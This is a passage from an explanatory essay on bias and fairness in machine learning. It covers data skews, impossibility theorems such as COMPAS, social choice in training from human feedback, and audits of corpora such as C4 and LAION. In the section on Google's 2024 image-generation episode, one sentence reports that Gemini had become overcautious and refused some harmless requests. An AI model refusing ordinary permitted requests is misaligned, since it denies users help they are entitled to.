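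### Accurate data with unfair results

Stinson looks for cases where nobody could reasonably call the data wrong. In the 2020/21 school year, school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order. The boards had trouble hiring enough teachers, and the classes at the end of the alphabet got theirs last. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for school to start.

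The list of names was accurate and complete, so there were no errors in the data to fix. Alphabetical order does no harm at a conference where every registration desk is open. It became unfair when the boards used it to decide which children would wait for a scarce teacher, a decision they could have made by drawing lots. Because the case involved no trained model, we can learn little from it about how common such problems are in machine learning, but it does show that correct data does not guarantee a fair outcome.

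Stinson's next example did involve a model. When Covid-19 led the United Kingdom to cancel its A-level exams in 2020, a model used each school's past results to adjust the grades teachers had given. If no pupil at a school had ever received the top grade, the model could not predict one, however good that year's best pupil was. The adjustments tended to help pupils at private schools and hurt those at state schools in poor areas. The past results were complete and, Stinson argues, probably less biased than the teachers' grades. The unfairness came from tying pupils' grades so closely to their school's record.

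Stinson also cites a standard clustering method that can neglect a small group even in made-up data with no errors. The method places a fixed number of centres to minimise the total distance from each point to its nearest centre. Suppose it is used to site two clinics on a road where 500 people live at kilometre 0, 500 at kilometre 10 and 10 at kilometre 30. Clinics at 0 and 10 give a total distance of 200 kilometres, all travelled by the ten people at kilometre 30. Clinics at 5 and 30 give a total of 5,000, so the method chooses the first plan. If the goal were instead to minimise the average distance for whichever group is worse off, it would choose the second plan, where that average is 5 kilometres rather than 20.

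### Objectives and neutral language in 2026

In *Language Bias in LVLMs*, Chen and Li (2026) tried to separate the effect of a training objective from that of the data. They studied vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They use "language bias" to mean that a model relies too much on text and neglects the picture. For example, the model may mention a fire hydrant because street scenes often have one. This kind of bias does not directly concern social groups.

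While training LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, researchers tracked how much the probability of the correct answer rose when the model had both the picture and the question, and when it had only the question. The two rose almost together, which means much of the apparent progress was better guessing from the question alone. The researchers then added a penalty for any change in the answer's probability without the picture. In a separate test, they kept the usual objective and added 160,000 carefully prepared captions. The table shows how often the model's answers described something false on one benchmark.

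| | Usual objective | Objective with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 59% | 57% |
| With 160,000 extra captions | 52% | 48% |

Better data helped more than the new objective here, and the two together helped most. On a second benchmark, they were about equally useful. The error rate fell from 54.7% to 52.0% with the captions, 52.2% with the penalty and 49.9% with both. Chen and Li consider such automatic tests unreliable, so they also had people check descriptions of 100 pictures. In that check, the penalty reduced the number of errors from 155 to 121 without any new data. The objective therefore has its own effect, but their results don't justify neglecting the data.

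A study of children's stories suggests that attempts to remove bias can also create it. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked six language models to continue a story in which an animal says it must go to a farm, kitchen, river or store. The seven animals included bears, cats and pigs, and the prompt never mentioned their sex. Of 23,800 stories, 40.6% referred to the animal as "he" and 2.2% as "she". Two stories used "they", and the rest used "it" or avoided pronouns.

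Copying from books does not fully explain why the AI stories favoured male animals. *'Virtually Absent'* (Nield, 2026) reports that male animals were about twice as common as female ones in 300 popular children's books, but 19 times as common in the AI stories. Part of that gap may come from the task. When 1,327 readers of The Pudding, an online magazine, completed a nearly identical story, 39.8% wrote about a male animal and 13.4% about a female one, a ratio of about three to one.

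The readers got only the version about the river, for which the models' figures were 31.6% and 2.8%. On that story, the models wrote about male animals less often than people did. They replaced nearly all the females with "it", but only some of the males.

Walsh, quoted by the University of Washington (2026), hypothesizes that developers use neutral language to avoid gender bias in ambiguous cases. The differences between models fit this hypothesis. OpenAI's GPT-4o made 40% of the animals male and its newer GPT-5.1 made 65%, which suggests that post-training plays a part, though Finkley and colleagues could not rule out differences in pretraining data or architecture.

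Choosing only the most probable word does not explain the result, because most of the models were set to pick words according to their own probabilities, and making the choice more or less random changed little. Olmo 3, which made 85% of the animals gender-neutral and 3% female, would be the best model for a follow-up because its developers have published its training data.

### How much of the dispute is about words

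People who think bias comes mainly from data can accept most of this evidence. The children in the kitchen pictures are part of the data, and a curator who labelled and balanced them would remove that cue. Healthcare cost was a column in a dataset, and replacing it means relabelling the data. If the models learned to avoid "she" in post-training, they learned it from example answers and ratings, which are also data. When LeCun argued with Gebru, he listed architecture and objectives as sources of bias too, and claimed only that data was the main one.

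In these cases the two sides would often make the same change but describe it differently, and the description can affect who feels responsible. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019), a retitled version of Suresh and Guttag's paper, objects that the phrase "data is biased" treats data as a fixed object and hides the decisions that produced it. The choice to predict cost was one such decision. Hooker similarly complains that people who design models can treat bias as somebody else's problem if they believe it all comes from the dataset.

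In other cases, the disagreement is real. Zhao and colleagues' adjustment, Wang and colleagues' critic, and Chen and Li's penalty all changed the results while the data stayed the same. If a model merely reflected its data, none of these methods would have had any effect.

In practice, a curator may not find every cue that could in principle be balanced. Even after the images are balanced for children, clothes, furniture and thousands of other things may appear more often with one sex, and each would need a label. The critic needs labels only for who is a man and who is a woman, and it can discourage the model from using cues that nobody has listed. But neither a critic nor a penalty can supply what was never in the data, so no choice of objective will teach a model Swahili if a filter has removed every page of it.

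## The view that some skews are disagreements about values

A curator who balances a dataset and an engineer who adds a penalty to the training objective both need to know what result they want. Some researchers think choosing that result is often the hardest part, because people disagree on moral grounds about the target distribution for some content. More data about what the world is like cannot settle a moral disagreement about how a model should portray the world or treat the people in it.

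Pictures of chief executives are an example. If women appear in 20% of the ones an image generator makes, its representation bias depends on the target:

| Target | Women's target share | Representation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Today's workforce, if women run 5% of large companies | 5% | 0.15 |
| Equal shares | 50% | 0.30 |
| The user's country, if women run 20% of companies there | 20% | 0 |

Each of these targets is defensible. Someone who treats the pictures as information about the world will want them to match the workforce. Someone who worries that girls will rule out a job they see only men doing will want equal shares. Someone designing a poster for a local business may want people who look like local executives.

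Most nurses are women, so equal shares of men and women would mean adding examples of men. Someone who wants equal shares for executives but shares that match the actual workforce for nurses needs a further reason, such as that executives have more power. Others may reject that reason, and counting nurses can't settle the disagreement.

### Google's correction and the audit of 2026

In February 2024, Google faced objections after users posted pictures its chatbot Gemini had made of Black and Asian soldiers in Second World War German uniforms and of American founding fathers who weren't white. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world and earlier image generators had tended to show white people. It withdrew Gemini's feature for generating pictures of people about three weeks after launching it. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president,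 explained that the tuning had failed to allow for requests that clearly should not show a range. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

Some of the complaints were about errors rather than values. A request for a picture of a German soldier in 1943 has a largely factual answer, and a user who asks for a white veterinarian should get one. Google could fix both faults without deciding how people should look when a user doesn't specify. But some critics thought Google should not adjust the mix of people at all, so a more accurate adjustment would not satisfy them.

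Later image generators still differ widely in whom they show by default. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 in late January 2026. The study asked each model for a photorealistic picture of "a person", "a human being", "an individual" and "someone", 400 times each, which gave 3,200 pictures in total. Software estimated the gender, race and age of the person in each picture.

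| | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Women, all requests | 93.7% | 29.4% |
| Women, "a human being" | 86.5% | 0.8% |
| Women, "someone" | 99.5% | 72.5% |
| White | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| Average age | 26.5 | 31.7 |

The two models have large skews in opposite directions, which partly cancel out when their pictures are pooled, leaving a mild skew of 61.5% women. Balestrio suggests that Google may have over-corrected for male bias in its training data, while OpenAI's model stayed closer to what is on the web. This is a guess, because he could see only the outputs. If Google had tuned its model for diversity in general, one would also expect more variety in race, but the software classified none of Gemini's 1,600 people as Black or Asian.

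The racial figures depend on the software's categories. Most of Gemini's pictures of "a person" had medium skin tones, although the software classified nearly all of Gemini's people as white. Balestrio thinks the makeup on many of the women partly explains the darker colouring.

Even so, the audit shows that people can agree a result is wrong without agreeing on what it should be. A result that is 96% white is far from the world's population, from that of the United States and from equal shares, and would match the population of only some countries. A developer could bring it much closer to most of the targets people defend before having to choose among them.

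### Fairness goals that conflict mathematically

People sometimes say that disputes like these have no known solution. They may mean that some fairness goals are mathematically incompatible, that people disagree about what the data records, or that nobody has found an agreed way to combine conflicting values. Answering one of these claims may not answer the others.

The mathematical claim became well known through COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as comparable white defendants to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could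 be right, because four quantities are tied together in every group:

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- The false positive rate is the share of people who don't reoffend but whom the score flags as high risk.
- The base rate, *p*, is the share of the group who reoffend, so *p*/(1 − *p*) is the number of reoffenders for each person who doesn't reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who do reoffend. (1 − PPV)/PPV is therefore the number of false alarms for each correct flag.
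- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score misses, so 1 − FNR is the share it catches.

Multiplying reoffenders per non-reoffender by correct flags per reoffender and by false alarms per correct flag gives false alarms per non-reoffender, which is the false positive rate. Now take two groups of 1,000 people and a score with a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in both:

| | Group A, base rate 50% | Group B, base rate 30% |
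|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders the score flags | 350 | 210 |
| Others the score flags | 150 | 90 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 150/500 = 30% | 90/700 ≈ 13% |

The score is equally reliable in both groups and flags the same share of reoffenders, but people in group A who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely as those in group B to get a high-risk rating. If that rating adds a year to a sentence, people who don't reoffend serve on average about two months longer in group A than in group B.

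A designer can choose which inequality to accept. To bring group A's false positive rate down to 13% with the same PPV, the score would have to miss 70% of A's reoffenders instead of 30%. Alternatively, the score could have a false positive rate of 20% and miss 30% of reoffenders in both groups. A high-risk rating would then be right 78% of the time for group A and 60% of the time for group B, so a judge who treated the two ratings alike would be too harsh on group B.

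Chouldechova analysed the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The recorded recidivism rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a score with equal positive predictive value for both groups had to have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both. Reweighting the training data to equalise the groups' recidivism rates would not remove this conflict, because the recorded rates would still differ among the defendants who come before the courts.

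But better predictions would reduce the conflict. With a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1, the false positive rates in the example fall to 10% and about 4%. They would be equal if the score produced no false positives or if the groups had the same base rate. Chouldechova found that allowing even a small difference in PPV gives a designer much more freedom to choose the error rates. The goals conflict only when people insist on meeting all of them exactly, and a compromise may sacrifice less than the theorem suggests.

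### Disagreement about what data measures

The base rates in Broward County come from new arrests or charges, which are a proxy for new crimes. Chouldechova notes that American police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the year she cites, so many people with no new arrest or charge may have reoffended. If the police catch offenders more often in one group than in another, part of the gap in base rates comes from policing.

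*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) uses this problem to explain why the same data can support opposite conclusions. Suppose arrest records show that 36% of group A and 24% of group B reoffended. The true rates could be 60% and 40%, with the police catching 60% of reoffenders in each group. They could also be 40% in both groups, with the police catching 90% of reoffenders in A and 60% in B. Both possibilities produce the same records, so collecting more of them would not show which is true.

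Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian turned this into a general theory in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016). They distinguish the construct space, which holds the qualities a decision should depend on, from the observed space, which holds what someone has measured. A college may want to admit students with ability and perseverance, but it sees exam scores and school grades. Since nobody can observe the construct space directly, any claim that a decision is fair needs an assumption about how the two spaces relate.

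People with the "what you see is what you get" worldview assume that the measurements are roughly right. Those with the "we're all equal" worldview assume that the groups have similar distributions of ability, so they attribute a large gap in scores to the measurement. Friedler and colleagues cite research showing that some verbal questions on the SAT, an American admissions test, worked differently for African-American students.

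The two worldviews lead to different admission rules. Suppose 30% of group A and 15% of group B score above a college's cut-off. If the scores are accurate, a single cut-off treats similar applicants alike, and admitting equal shares of each group means turning away better-qualified members of A. If the groups are instead equally able, a single cut-off turns away capable members of B, and admitting equal shares corrects this. Friedler and colleagues prove versions of both results and show that each kind of rule fails under the other worldview. Under a strict definition of fairness, no yes-or-no decision is fair, because two nearly identical applicants can fall on opposite sides of the cut-off.

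A curator makes the same assumption when preparing data. Reweighting the records until both groups have equal success rates makes sense if the groups are in fact equal and the records are distorted, but not if the records are accurate. Some disputes over the political leaning of a corpus are similar, since people disagree about whether an imbalance reflects the facts or the sources.

But disagreement about what data measures need not be moral. Researchers may be able to check arrest records against surveys that ask people about crimes they have committed or suffered. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) stresses that the construct space is unknowable, but partial evidence about it can still make one worldview more plausible in a particular case. Such evidence has less effect on a second version of "we're all equal" that Friedler and colleagues describe. In this version,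 the groups may really differ in achievement, but a college should ignore the difference because it comes from things outside the applicants' control, such as the quality of their schools. Measuring achievement better doesn't help decide whether the college should ignore the difference.

### How labels carry values

Even when people share a rule, how a developer asks about it affects the labels. In *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues made up codes for office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. Each code banned three features. Participants in the dog experiment, for example, looked for animals that were large, badly groomed or aggressive, according to the University of Toronto.

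One group of participants produced fact labels by ticking the features they saw without being told the rule, and the researchers counted any tick as a violation. Another group produced norm labels. They read the rule, judged whether each dog broke it, and then picked the features that justified the verdict. Each code had 2,000 pictures or comments, and 20 people labelled every one under each condition.

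Fact labels produced more violations than the other method under all four codes. The two methods should have agreed if judging a violation only required spotting the features. The gap was between 15 and 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points for clothing and comments. For meals, 37.8% of the pictures received significantly different labels, rising to 63% among pictures on which people often disagreed.

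The researchers tested other explanations. Counting any one of three ticks as a violation might inflate the total, but people who knew the rule were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 individual features. Telling the fact group what the labels were about, such as whether a meal was healthy, did not close the gap. Asking whether an item complied with a rule instead of whether it broke one made no significant difference. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation because a wrong verdict could harm someone, whereas a wrong description is only inaccurate.

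Models trained on fact labels learned the harsher standard and wrongly reported more violations. They lost about as much accuracy as if the researchers had randomly corrupted 20% to 40% of the labels or discarded 50% to 95% of the data. For the forum comments, switching to norm labels raised accuracy by 5.5%, while using a larger model with fact labels raised it by 2.1%.

These scores are measured against the norm labels as the correct answers, which makes sense if the aim is to reproduce human judgment. The researchers leave open whether people ought to establish the facts first and then apply a rule mechanically. They recruited everyone through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, so the gaps might be larger or smaller in other populations. But a developer who collects only facts, hoping to keep values out of the data, still ends up with a policy, and in these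 experiments that policy was stricter than the one people applied themselves.

### No agreed way to combine values

Even if developers knew exactly what every rater valued, they would still have to decide what to do when raters disagree. Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* that this problem would remain even if someone discovered the true morality, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about how to live, and evidence and argument alone are unlikely to bring them together. Building one group's doctrine into a powerful technology would therefore impose it on everyone else. Gabriel instead asks which principles people with different beliefs could accept as fair.

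He considers several ways of finding them, including looking for principles that people already share for different reasons, as many religious and secular traditions support human rights. This works best for rights against violence and other serious harm, which have wide support but don't determine how many chief executives should be women. A review of 84 documents on AI ethics, most of them from economically developed countries, found that they converged on broad principles such as fairness. But people who agree on fairness as a principle may disagree about whether it covers only procedures or also who ends up better off.

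Another approach uses John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thinks they would want safe systems and might give priority to the worst-off. People could still disagree about how those principles apply to an image search or a language corpus.

The remaining option is to add up people's views, and developers already do this when they train on human feedback. A reward model learns from raters' comparisons which answers people prefer, and its scores then guide the language model's training. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usual method assumes one true reward and treats disagreement as noise around it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the result as a hidden ballot,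 because the training formula works as a voting rule that nobody openly chose.

The choice of voting rule can decide the outcome. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters. In the case of the chief executives, option A could be matching the workforce, B equal shares, and C matching the user's country.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
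| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

- The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A.
- Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and passes its six votes to those voters' second choices. A then beats B by 12 to 11.
- Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. A majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. The method drops the narrowest of these results, A's 12–11 win over B, and B comes first.

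The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are three or more options, the only rules for combining people's rankings that meet certain conditions make one person a dictator. The rule must accept any set of individual rankings and always produce a consistent collective one. If everyone prefers X to Y, the group must too, and its choice between X and Y must not depend on what people think of Z.

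*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies this theorem to human feedback and adds a result by Amartya Sen, that letting people make their own private choices can conflict with what everybody prefers. In Sen's example, a prude wants nobody to read a scandalous novel but would rather read it himself than let a lewd neighbour enjoy it. The neighbour most wants the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each decides only about his own reading, the neighbour reads the book and the prude does not, although both would prefer the reverse.

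Mishra concludes that human feedback cannot align one model with everyone. This is strictly true, but it does not mean that every rule for combining people's preferences is equally bad. Conitzer and colleagues draw a more practical lesson from Arrow's theorem, that a workable rule must let the choice between two options depend partly on the other options. Many rules do this, and researchers can compare their advantages.

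*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Yang, 2025) measures how far a training method can fall short, in the worst case, of the highest average satisfaction users could have had. The most common methods can do exponentially worse than that, or worse still, depending on which pairs of answers the raters compare. Nash learning from human feedback has the smallest worst-case shortfall that any method can guarantee. Choosing average satisfaction as the goal is another value judgment, but people who accept it have a reason to prefer Nash learning.

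### What the replies can answer

Although the theorem still holds, context can sometimes settle the choice in practice by showing which fairness goal matters most. When a high-risk rating leads to a longer sentence, a false alarm harms the defendant, so there is a strong case for equal false positive rates. Chouldechova notes that American federal probation services use another risk score to decide who gets extra support. A false alarm there may give someone help they didn't need, which is arguably better than missing someone who did. In image generation, context can settle the target for historical requests but not for a request for "a person".

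Users could also set the target themselves. Mishra recommends models aligned with particular groups on particular matters, and an image generator could let each user choose between matching the workforce and equal shares. This answers the procedural claim for outputs that mainly affect the user, because people no longer need to make one collective choice. It works less well when the output affects someone else. For example, a court that let each judge pick a definition of fairness would treat defendants unequally. People may also care what pictures others see, and preferences of this kind cause the conflict in Sen's example.

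Using the norms of the user's country has similar limits. Gabriel objects that some countries' practices are oppressive and that broad local support does not justify building them into a model. He adds that advanced AI may be a global technology that developers cannot easily divide by country.

Pluralistic alignment methods preserve disagreement rather than averaging it away. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) distinguishes three forms. A distributional model gives different answers in the same proportions as a population holds them. An Overton model presents the range of reasonable views in a single answer, and a steerable model adopts a perspective the user chooses. These methods partly address the procedural claim, because the developer does not need to pick one view. But a distributional model needs a reference population, and choosing between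 Americans, the model's users and all of humanity is another choice of target.

*Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) studies how to represent many people's rankings with a small set of reward functions. It proves that efficient algorithms can always satisfy some definitions of fair representation, but that one based on comparing options two at a time is sometimes impossible to satisfy.

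Public deliberation goes further than counting existing opinions, since people may change their minds after hearing one another. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) favours principles that come from a fair process of social deliberation and that people actively endorse. It mentions efforts to gather such principles from representative samples of the public and from the communities AI affects most. Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing raters the way citizens' assemblies are chosen, so that a small group reflects a whole population. Deliberation addresses the procedural claim and may help with disagreements about measurement if participants examine how the data was collected, but it cannot make incompatible fairness goals compatible.

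A fair decision also doesn't need everyone's agreement. Gabriel argues that voting can give principles a legitimacy that good arguments alone cannot, because people have endorsed them. Citizens regularly accept laws they voted against if they had a say and can try again. This is perhaps the strongest reply to the procedural claim, because it rejects the idea that a solution must satisfy everybody. On this view, a public body can also choose among incompatible fairness goals, or adopt a working assumption about flawed records, without claiming to have proved its choice right.

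A legitimate decision can still be wrong, and Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, since past societies widely accepted serious injustices. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) therefore treats alignment as a continuing task of governance rather than a problem engineers solve once. The people affected need ways to contest how developers set objectives and evaluate systems.

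Developers can make their choices easier to contest without waiting for a vote. In *Values in science and AI alignment research*, Dung observes that judging whether a model's text is racially biased depends on ethical and political values, and that researchers seldom state theirs. He discusses the reply that science can make conditional claims, such as that a generator has a bias of 0.30 if the target is equal shares. People with different values can all accept that statement. Mishra proposes that developers publish the voting rule they use to combine human feedback in the document that accompanies each model.

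## Can skews be found and measured?

To measure a dataset's bias against a target such as equal shares, someone must first count the groups in it. That is easy with 1,000 captioned photographs, but a web corpus has billions of pages, and few of them record who wrote them, in which country or in which dialect. Auditors therefore use a proxy that a computer can read from each page, such as its address, spelling or vocabulary, and their results depend on how well that proxy identifies the groups.

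### Tracing pages to sites and countries

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) published one of the first thorough audits of training data in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. They examined C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google made by filtering Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. Google had published only the scripts for rebuilding C4, and running them cost thousands of dollars. Dodge, Sap and colleagues offered the corpus for download and described its 365 million English documents.

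Google's patent search supplied more text than any other site. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, such as Japan's, so translation software may have written much of the English text of those patents.

The team looked up the server locations of 175,000 randomly chosen pages to estimate which countries the text came from. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of them. India, Pakistan, Nigeria and the Philippines each have tens of millions of English speakers, but they hosted only 3.4%, 0.06%, 0.03% and 0.1% as many pages as the United States. For Nigeria, that is about 27 pages. But a Nigerian newspaper that rents a server in Virginia counts as American, so the figures probably understate how much Nigerians wrote.

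Newer audits combine more clues but still can't match most pages to a country. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to identify a country from the web address of each of the 30.9 billion documents in two open corpora, FineWeb and FineWeb-2, and succeeded for 25.61%. An address ending in .com, for example, can belong to someone in any country.

The team then compared its labels with the server's location and the country declared in the page's code. Even the labels it rated most reliable matched the server's country only 21.9% of the time and the declared country 41.4% of the time. These mismatches aren't necessarily mistakes. A French company may host a page of Egyptian recipes in Arabic, and people could reasonably assign it to either country.

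The number of pages can also hide how few sources there are. In 34% of the language-country combinations that the team studied closely, one site supplied more than half of the documents. In a few, every document came from one site, typically a multilingual portal or a content farm that publishes machine translations.

A sample can show gaps that aren't in the full corpus. An earlier version of the audit used only about 2% of the English text, and the Caribbean seemed to have almost nothing on any of the 14 cultural topics. In the full corpus, every region had at least 50 documents on every topic.

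Collections of captioned pictures show a similar concentration. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) examined five of them and traced between 60.9% and 76.5% of the items with a known country to Europe, North America and Oceania. The United States came first in four collections. Iceland narrowly beat it in the fifth, with 10.24% of the items. Iceland has about 400,000 people, so its share probably reflects how websites are registered or hosted more than who took the pictures.

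### Word lists and classifiers

Another method is to search for telltale words. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, covering both spelling and vocabulary. For each pair, they calculated the American form's share of the two forms' combined occurrences in a corpus. All six pretraining corpora they examined leaned American. The average American share ranged from 73% in Wikipedia to 87% in a collection of books for spelling, and from 61% to 75% for vocabulary. In 21 public post-training datasets, 76% of the 28.9 million matches were American.

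Nayeem and Rafiei compare these figures with equal shares of American and British English, which is one possible target. The United States has about five times as many people as the United Kingdom, so a corpus that matched the two populations would be about 83% American. By that standard, most of these corpora contain too little American English. But India, Nigeria and Australia also inherited British conventions, and including their English speakers would make the target for American English much lower.

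Word lists work badly when the same word has innocent and offensive uses. C4's makers removed every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues compared the corpus with a version made without this step and found that the list had removed fewer than 8% of the documents but 21% of the text. The removed documents therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens, against 430 for the others, presumably because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word. When the team grouped 100,000 of the removed documents by subject, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics.

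The team also examined whose English the list had removed, using a classifier that other researchers had trained on tweets. Those researchers had used the tweets' locations and American census data to link words with ethnic groups. According to this classifier, the list removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. The remaining documents were 97.8% white-aligned English and 0.07% African American English.

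Classifiers can also label pictures. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used them to label almost 200 million images of people in a large open collection of captioned web pictures. About 42% appeared to be men and 35% women. Race or ethnicity was unclear for more than half, and 28% appeared white, about four times as many as the next largest group, Black people.

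Some labels are uncertain because people themselves disagree. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the race classifier's agreement with human annotators was 0.64, and the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.65, so a better classifier would hardly help. For the cultural topics in FineWeb, agreement between two annotators was only 0.25 when they assigned groups of documents to the 14 topics. Even where they settled on an answer, the automatic label matched it only 22.4% of the time. Al Ghussin and colleagues therefore treat their results by topic as exploratory.

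### Why rare content is hard to count

Even a fairly accurate classifier can fail when the trait it detects is rare. Suppose 3% of documents have some trait, and a classifier flags 60% of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Out of 10,000 documents, 300 have the trait, and the classifier flags 180 of these. It also flags 194 of the other 9,700. The estimated share is therefore 3.7%, and more than half of the flagged documents don't have the trait.

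The reported share looks accurate only because the missed documents and the false alarms nearly cancel out. With the same classifier and a different true share, they don't:

| True share | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Reported share | Flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,800 | 140 | 19.4% | 7% |
| 3% | 180 | 194 | 3.7% | 52% |
| 0.3% | 18 | 199 | 2.2% | 92% |

The trait is 100 times as common in the first row as in the last, but the classifier's results make it look only nine times as common. An auditor who compared two corpora this way would greatly underestimate the difference between them.

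If the auditor knows the classifier's error rates, there is a standard correction:

true share = (reported share − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

With the figures above, this gives (0.0374 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02) = 0.03, which is the true share. But the result is very sensitive to the assumed false alarm rate. If the auditor assumes 1% instead of 2%, the corrected share is 4.6%, and if the auditor assumes 3%, it is 1.3%.

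Error rates are hard to measure precisely because they change with the material. Girrbach and colleagues' gender classifier was right for 97.2% of their own test pictures, 95% of those in a second collection and 90% of those in a third, although mistakes in the third collection's labels may explain part of the drop.

This makes the dialect figures for C4 uncertain. If the classifier wrongly labelled one document in 2,000 as African American English, those errors would make up 0.05 percentage points of the 0.07%. The 42% removal rate could also be inaccurate, because a classifier trained on tweets might mistake explicit slang by other writers for African American English, and the word list would have removed much of that slang anyway.

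Reading documents by hand avoids the classifier's errors, but rare kinds of document take a lot of reading to find. A random sample of 1,000 documents from C4 would contain, on average, fewer than one labelled African American English, and finding 100 would mean reading about 140,000. Left- and right-leaning documents are also hard to count this way, since most web pages aren't about politics.

### Counting which words occur together

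Association bias depends on what appears together, and a common way to measure this is pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(*x*, *y*) = log₂ [ P(*x* and *y*) / (P(*x*) × P(*y*)) ]

Suppose 200 out of 1,000 captions mention a woman and 100 mention an engineer. If the two were unrelated, 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of the captions, or 20, would mention both. If five do, the pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log₂(0.005 / 0.02) = −2, meaning the pair occurs a quarter as often as expected. If 40 do, the PMI is +1, meaning the pair occurs twice as often as expected. A PMI of zero means there is no association.

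PMI is unreliable for rare words. If a word appears in a single caption that happens to mention a woman, its PMI with "woman" is log₂(0.001 / (0.001 × 0.2)), or about 2.3, which is higher than the score for the 40 engineers. Auditors therefore often ignore words below some minimum count.

Dodge and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI) to measure which mentions of identity were associated with removal from C4. Words for sexual orientation, such as "gay" and "lesbian", were more strongly associated with removal than words for race and ethnicity. PMI can't show whether those pages should have been removed, so the team read a sample of 50. They judged 22% of the documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

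Girrbach and colleagues searched the captions in LAION-400M for 63 words related to crime. People who looked Middle Eastern appeared with these words about three times as often as their share of the collection would predict, a PMI of 1.6. Black people appeared with them 51% more often than expected, and white people 22% less often. The counts do not separate suspects from victims or police officers, but a model trained on the same captions may not separate them either.

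An association in the data matters more if the model has it too. Dodge and colleagues found that 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" in C4 were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". That gap of 7.5 percentage points was 4.5 in New York Times articles and zero in Al Jazeera articles. They then tested UnifiedQA, which was built on a model trained on C4, with questions that made it choose between two ethnicities. It tended to link "Jewish" with good qualities and "Arab" with bad ones. The team stresses that they did not show that the text caused the model's bias.

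Girrbach and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for more than 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each category, they measured the share of women in pictures whose captions used the word, then compared it with how strongly a model linked the word to women. For a CLIP model, which matches pictures with captions, that share accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation between categories, depending on the test pictures. For two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, trained on similar data, the figure was about 64%. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the categories appeared with people who weren't white.

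This is good evidence that skews in data carry over to models, but it is still a correlation. Proving that a particular skew causes a particular bias requires changing the data and retraining the model.

### Why tests of finished models can mislead

Auditors who cannot see the training data have to test the model and infer skews in the data from its failures. A failure can have several causes, as the audits of face-analysis software showed, and the test itself may be faulty. In *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found biases in the widely used fairness tests, most of which are only in English. The training data may also include test material. Dodge and colleagues found that C4 contained 2% to 25% of the reference answers from several standard language tests.

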